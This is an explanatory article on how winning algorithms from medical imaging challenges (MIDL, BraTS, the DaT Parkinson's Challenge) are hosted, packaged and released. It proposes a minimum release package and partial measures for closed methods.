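The *Call for challenges* from MIDL, a conference on deep learning in medical imaging, promises that the best solutions will remain available on Grand Challenge, where any registered user can use them without installing anything. MIDL also expects each team to publish inference code and weights on GitHub under a permissive licence, with instructions for building a container, but does not ask for training code.

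MIDL's terms are unusually clear about what organisers must pay for and how long they must support a challenge. The conference waives the platform's basic fee of €5,000, but organisers still pay for storage and computing. They must support the challenge for at least five years, unless a new edition takes over. For AI challenges in general, *Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023) recommends that a grant cover at least one year of work after the event. One year of funding is enough to produce an overview paper and release the code in an orderly way, but it would not cover five years of hosting.

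Hosting also ties a method to its platform. Meine, Mou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Encapsulation of Medical Imaging AI Algorithms* that Grand Challenge's own software is open source, but the public site relies heavily on Amazon's cloud services. Another institution could in principle take over the site, but it would have to replace those services or pay for them.

#### Packaged winners

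The organisers of BraTS, the long-running brain tumour challenge, have packaged past winning algorithms for general use. *BraTS orchestrator* (Kofler, Rosier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs leading algorithms from the 2023 and 2024 challenges. The tool succeeds the BraTS Toolkit, which did the same for older entries. According to the current BraTS documentation, users install it with a single command, but they also need Docker. Docker requires administrator rights, which hospital staff may not have.

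The tool can also prepare scans as the algorithms require, including aligning them to the version of a standard brain that the challenge used. It can combine the outputs of several winners, for example by majority vote. It doesn't retrain anything, and the 2025 version did not accept scans in DICOM, the format hospitals use.

Packaged winners could allow a fairer comparison between years than published scores do. The 2019 BraTS winner had a mean Dice score of 0.887 for the whole tumour, and the 2023 winner had 0.929. Kofler and colleagues warn against reading this as pure progress. The 2023 training set was about three times larger, and experts had made its reference outlines by correcting the output of AI models, which may favour similar models. Running both winners on the same newly annotated scans would compare the finished programs fairly, but measuring how much of the gain came from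 the larger training set would also require the 2019 training code.

The containers of one developer, Myronenko, may be better preserved than the descriptions of the methods. Myronenko's entries placed in the top three in all five of the 2023 tumour-outlining tasks that Kofler and colleagues summarise, but the summary's table of methods has "N/A" in every column for these entries. Kofler and colleagues may simply not have had a description. Researchers can benchmark a program without knowing how it works, but they need a description to improve the method.

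There are also general collections, such as the MONAI Model Zoo for medical imaging, where Meine and colleagues counted 39 models in 2025. They consider MHub, another medical collection, more thorough because its staff review each model and wrap it in a standard container with a machine-readable list of inputs and outputs. Hugging Face, a large general site, accepts almost anything, and some models there have no description or don't work as uploaded. Curation makes a method easier to use, but it takes work, so a curated collection will probably never include every challenge winner.

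### Were the DaT winners released?

The organizers of the DaT Parkinson's Challenge, which ended on 16 September 2026, promised to put the winning entries in a national library. Teams had to classify brain scans as normal or abnormal. These scans help doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. Daley and Shah (2026), in *Meet the winners of the DaT Parkinson's Challenge*, report that 1,009 people joined. The Avengers won with a log-loss of 0.2532 on 524 hidden scans, ahead of NavAttack with 0.2731 and paulonium with 0.2732.

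On 18 October, Daley and Shah wrote that the organisers would make the winning models open source and list them in BOAS (Bibliothèque Ouverte d'Algorithmes en Santé), a French public library of health algorithms. It is unclear whether they have done so. No announcement of a BOAS entry has turned up, but less than three months have passed since the deadline, and the teams may have published code elsewhere.

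A BOAS entry may not preserve the code either. According to Health Data Hub's *La Bibliothèque ouverte d'algorithmes en santé (BOAS) en quelques chiffres* (2026), the library's resources in June included programs for removing patients' identities from scans and extracting health records. An entry that only links to a repository elsewhere will help people find a winner, but the link will stop working if the repository is taken down.

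According to DrivenData's *DaT Parkinson's Challenge* page, prizewinners could use only outside data and pretrained models whose licences allow broad reuse, including commercial use. This rule should remove one common obstacle to sharing, where a team discovers after winning that it has no right to publish its weights.

Retraining also depends on the organisers publishing the scans, as they promised. Teams had to delete their copies after the competition unless a separate licence let them keep the data, so even the winners may be unable to retrain their models until the scans are published.

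A full release would be much larger for some winners than for others. The Avengers averaged 100 models and added synthetic scans that other models had labelled. Anyone repeating the training would need those labels, or the models that produced them, and about three and a half days on two graphics processors. NavAttack trained everything on a laptop in about six hours. The three winners misclassified 57 to 60 of the 524 scans, so NavAttack's method could be the more practical baseline for researchers who need to retrain it, although The Avengers gave better probabilities.

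### A minimum release package

No single guideline covers everything a later researcher needs from a challenge winner. The following combination would prevent most of the failures seen in earlier reruns and reimplementations.

| Item | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Inference code, including preparation of the input and correction of the output | The network receives data in the wrong form and returns plausible but wrong results |
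| Model weights from the submitted entry | A retrained copy has a similar score but gives some patients different predictions |
| Training code | Nobody can adapt the method to another hospital's data or test which component mattered |
| Exact software versions, ideally with a container | The program stops running, or a changed default alters its output |
| Data splits, as a list of case numbers | Rebuilders select a different network, or later researchers test the model on cases it trained on |
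| Model-selection rule, including any choice made by hand | Rebuilders stop training too early or choose the wrong network |
| Random seeds, and scores from several seeds | Nobody can tell a missing detail from ordinary variation |
| A test case with its expected output | A faulty installation goes unnoticed |
| A licence for both the code and the weights | Others can read the code but have no clear right to use it |

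The first item is easy to underestimate. NavAttack found that aligning the DaT scans in a way that let the program rescale each brain "registers the disease away". Rescaling can change the length of the brain structure that the scan highlights, and paulonium reached an AUC of 0.89 with that length alone. A researcher who replaced a missing alignment step with this common one could ruin the method without seeing an error.

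The last step of inference can be just as easy to lose. NavAttack and paulonium both adjusted their final probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score z by a constant T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Suppose a normal scan has a raw score of 3. Without scaling, the predicted probability of disease is 0.95, and the scan adds 3.05 to the log-loss sum. With T = 1.5, the probability is 0.88 and the scan adds 2.13. A copy that lacked the constant would still put all the scans in the same order, so its AUC would be unchanged. A user who checked only the AUC would miss the fault, but in a challenge ranked by log-loss, the copy could rank several places lower.

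A test case catches such errors if the expected output includes the actual probabilities or outline. *BIAFLOWS* (2020), a paper on a platform for microscopy software, points out that developers often supply no test images, which makes it hard to know what a valid result looks like. If patient scans are private, the team can supply a public or synthetic scan instead. It should also state how large a difference from the expected output is acceptable, since graphics processors can produce slightly different numbers.

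Training code is the hardest item to check. Marot and colleagues note that inference code is relatively quick to test, whereas a final model often results from many rounds of training, so there may be no single script that produces it. A team could add a trial mode that trains on a few cases for a few minutes to catch missing files and wrong paths, but only a full run like PhysioNet's shows that the code can produce a working model.

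Teams that have submitted a container already have the inference code, weights and software environment. Organisers should also ask for the data splits, selection rule and seeds at submission, because these take little time to write down during development and may be impossible to recover a year later. Marot and colleagues say that when teams submit only predictions, organisers can require code only from those who claim a prize, since the others often won't bother to provide it. The threat of exclusion in ISLES'26 applies to every team, not just prize claimants.

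### Partial measures for closed methods

A team that can't publish its code, for example because a company plans to sell the method, can still let others test it.

| Measure | What outsiders can do | What they can't do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Run the method on scans they are allowed to upload | Retrain it, or use it on data that must stay in the hospital | The owner changes the model or closes the service |
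| Container under licence | Run a fixed version on their own computers | Retrain it, or find out easily why it fails | The licence expires or restricts publication of results |
| Code held by the organisers | Ask the organisers to check or rerun the method | Run it themselves | The organisers lose the code or have no right to share it |

A container under a research licence is usually the best option for benchmarking a winner without public code. The program stays the same, patient data need not leave the hospital, and researchers can compare the program with a new method on any suitable scans. The licence should explicitly allow them to publish the results, including bad ones. A hosted service is easier to use, but its owner should keep the winning version available under a fixed version number. Otherwise, a later comparison may involve a different model.

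Sharing code with the organisers alone is the weakest measure unless they also have permission to use it later. ODELIA 2025 requires its five best teams to make their code available to the organisers and only encourages public release. CHIMERA-agent accepts either a public or a private GitHub repository if the code has a permissive licence, but a permissive licence on a private repository does little for outsiders unless someone with access shares the code.

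Organisers can also separate open and closed methods from the start. FOMO26, a challenge on pretrained networks, has one track with a shared training dataset and full code release, and another that allows private data and proprietary pipelines. Companies can get an independent score in the second track, and researchers can choose a baseline from the first.

If a challenge has only one track, organisers who hold a team's private code can agree with the team on a date or event after which they may publish it. The team might accept release after five years, or once it stops selling or supporting the product. By then the code would have lost much of its commercial value, but researchers could still use it as a baseline.
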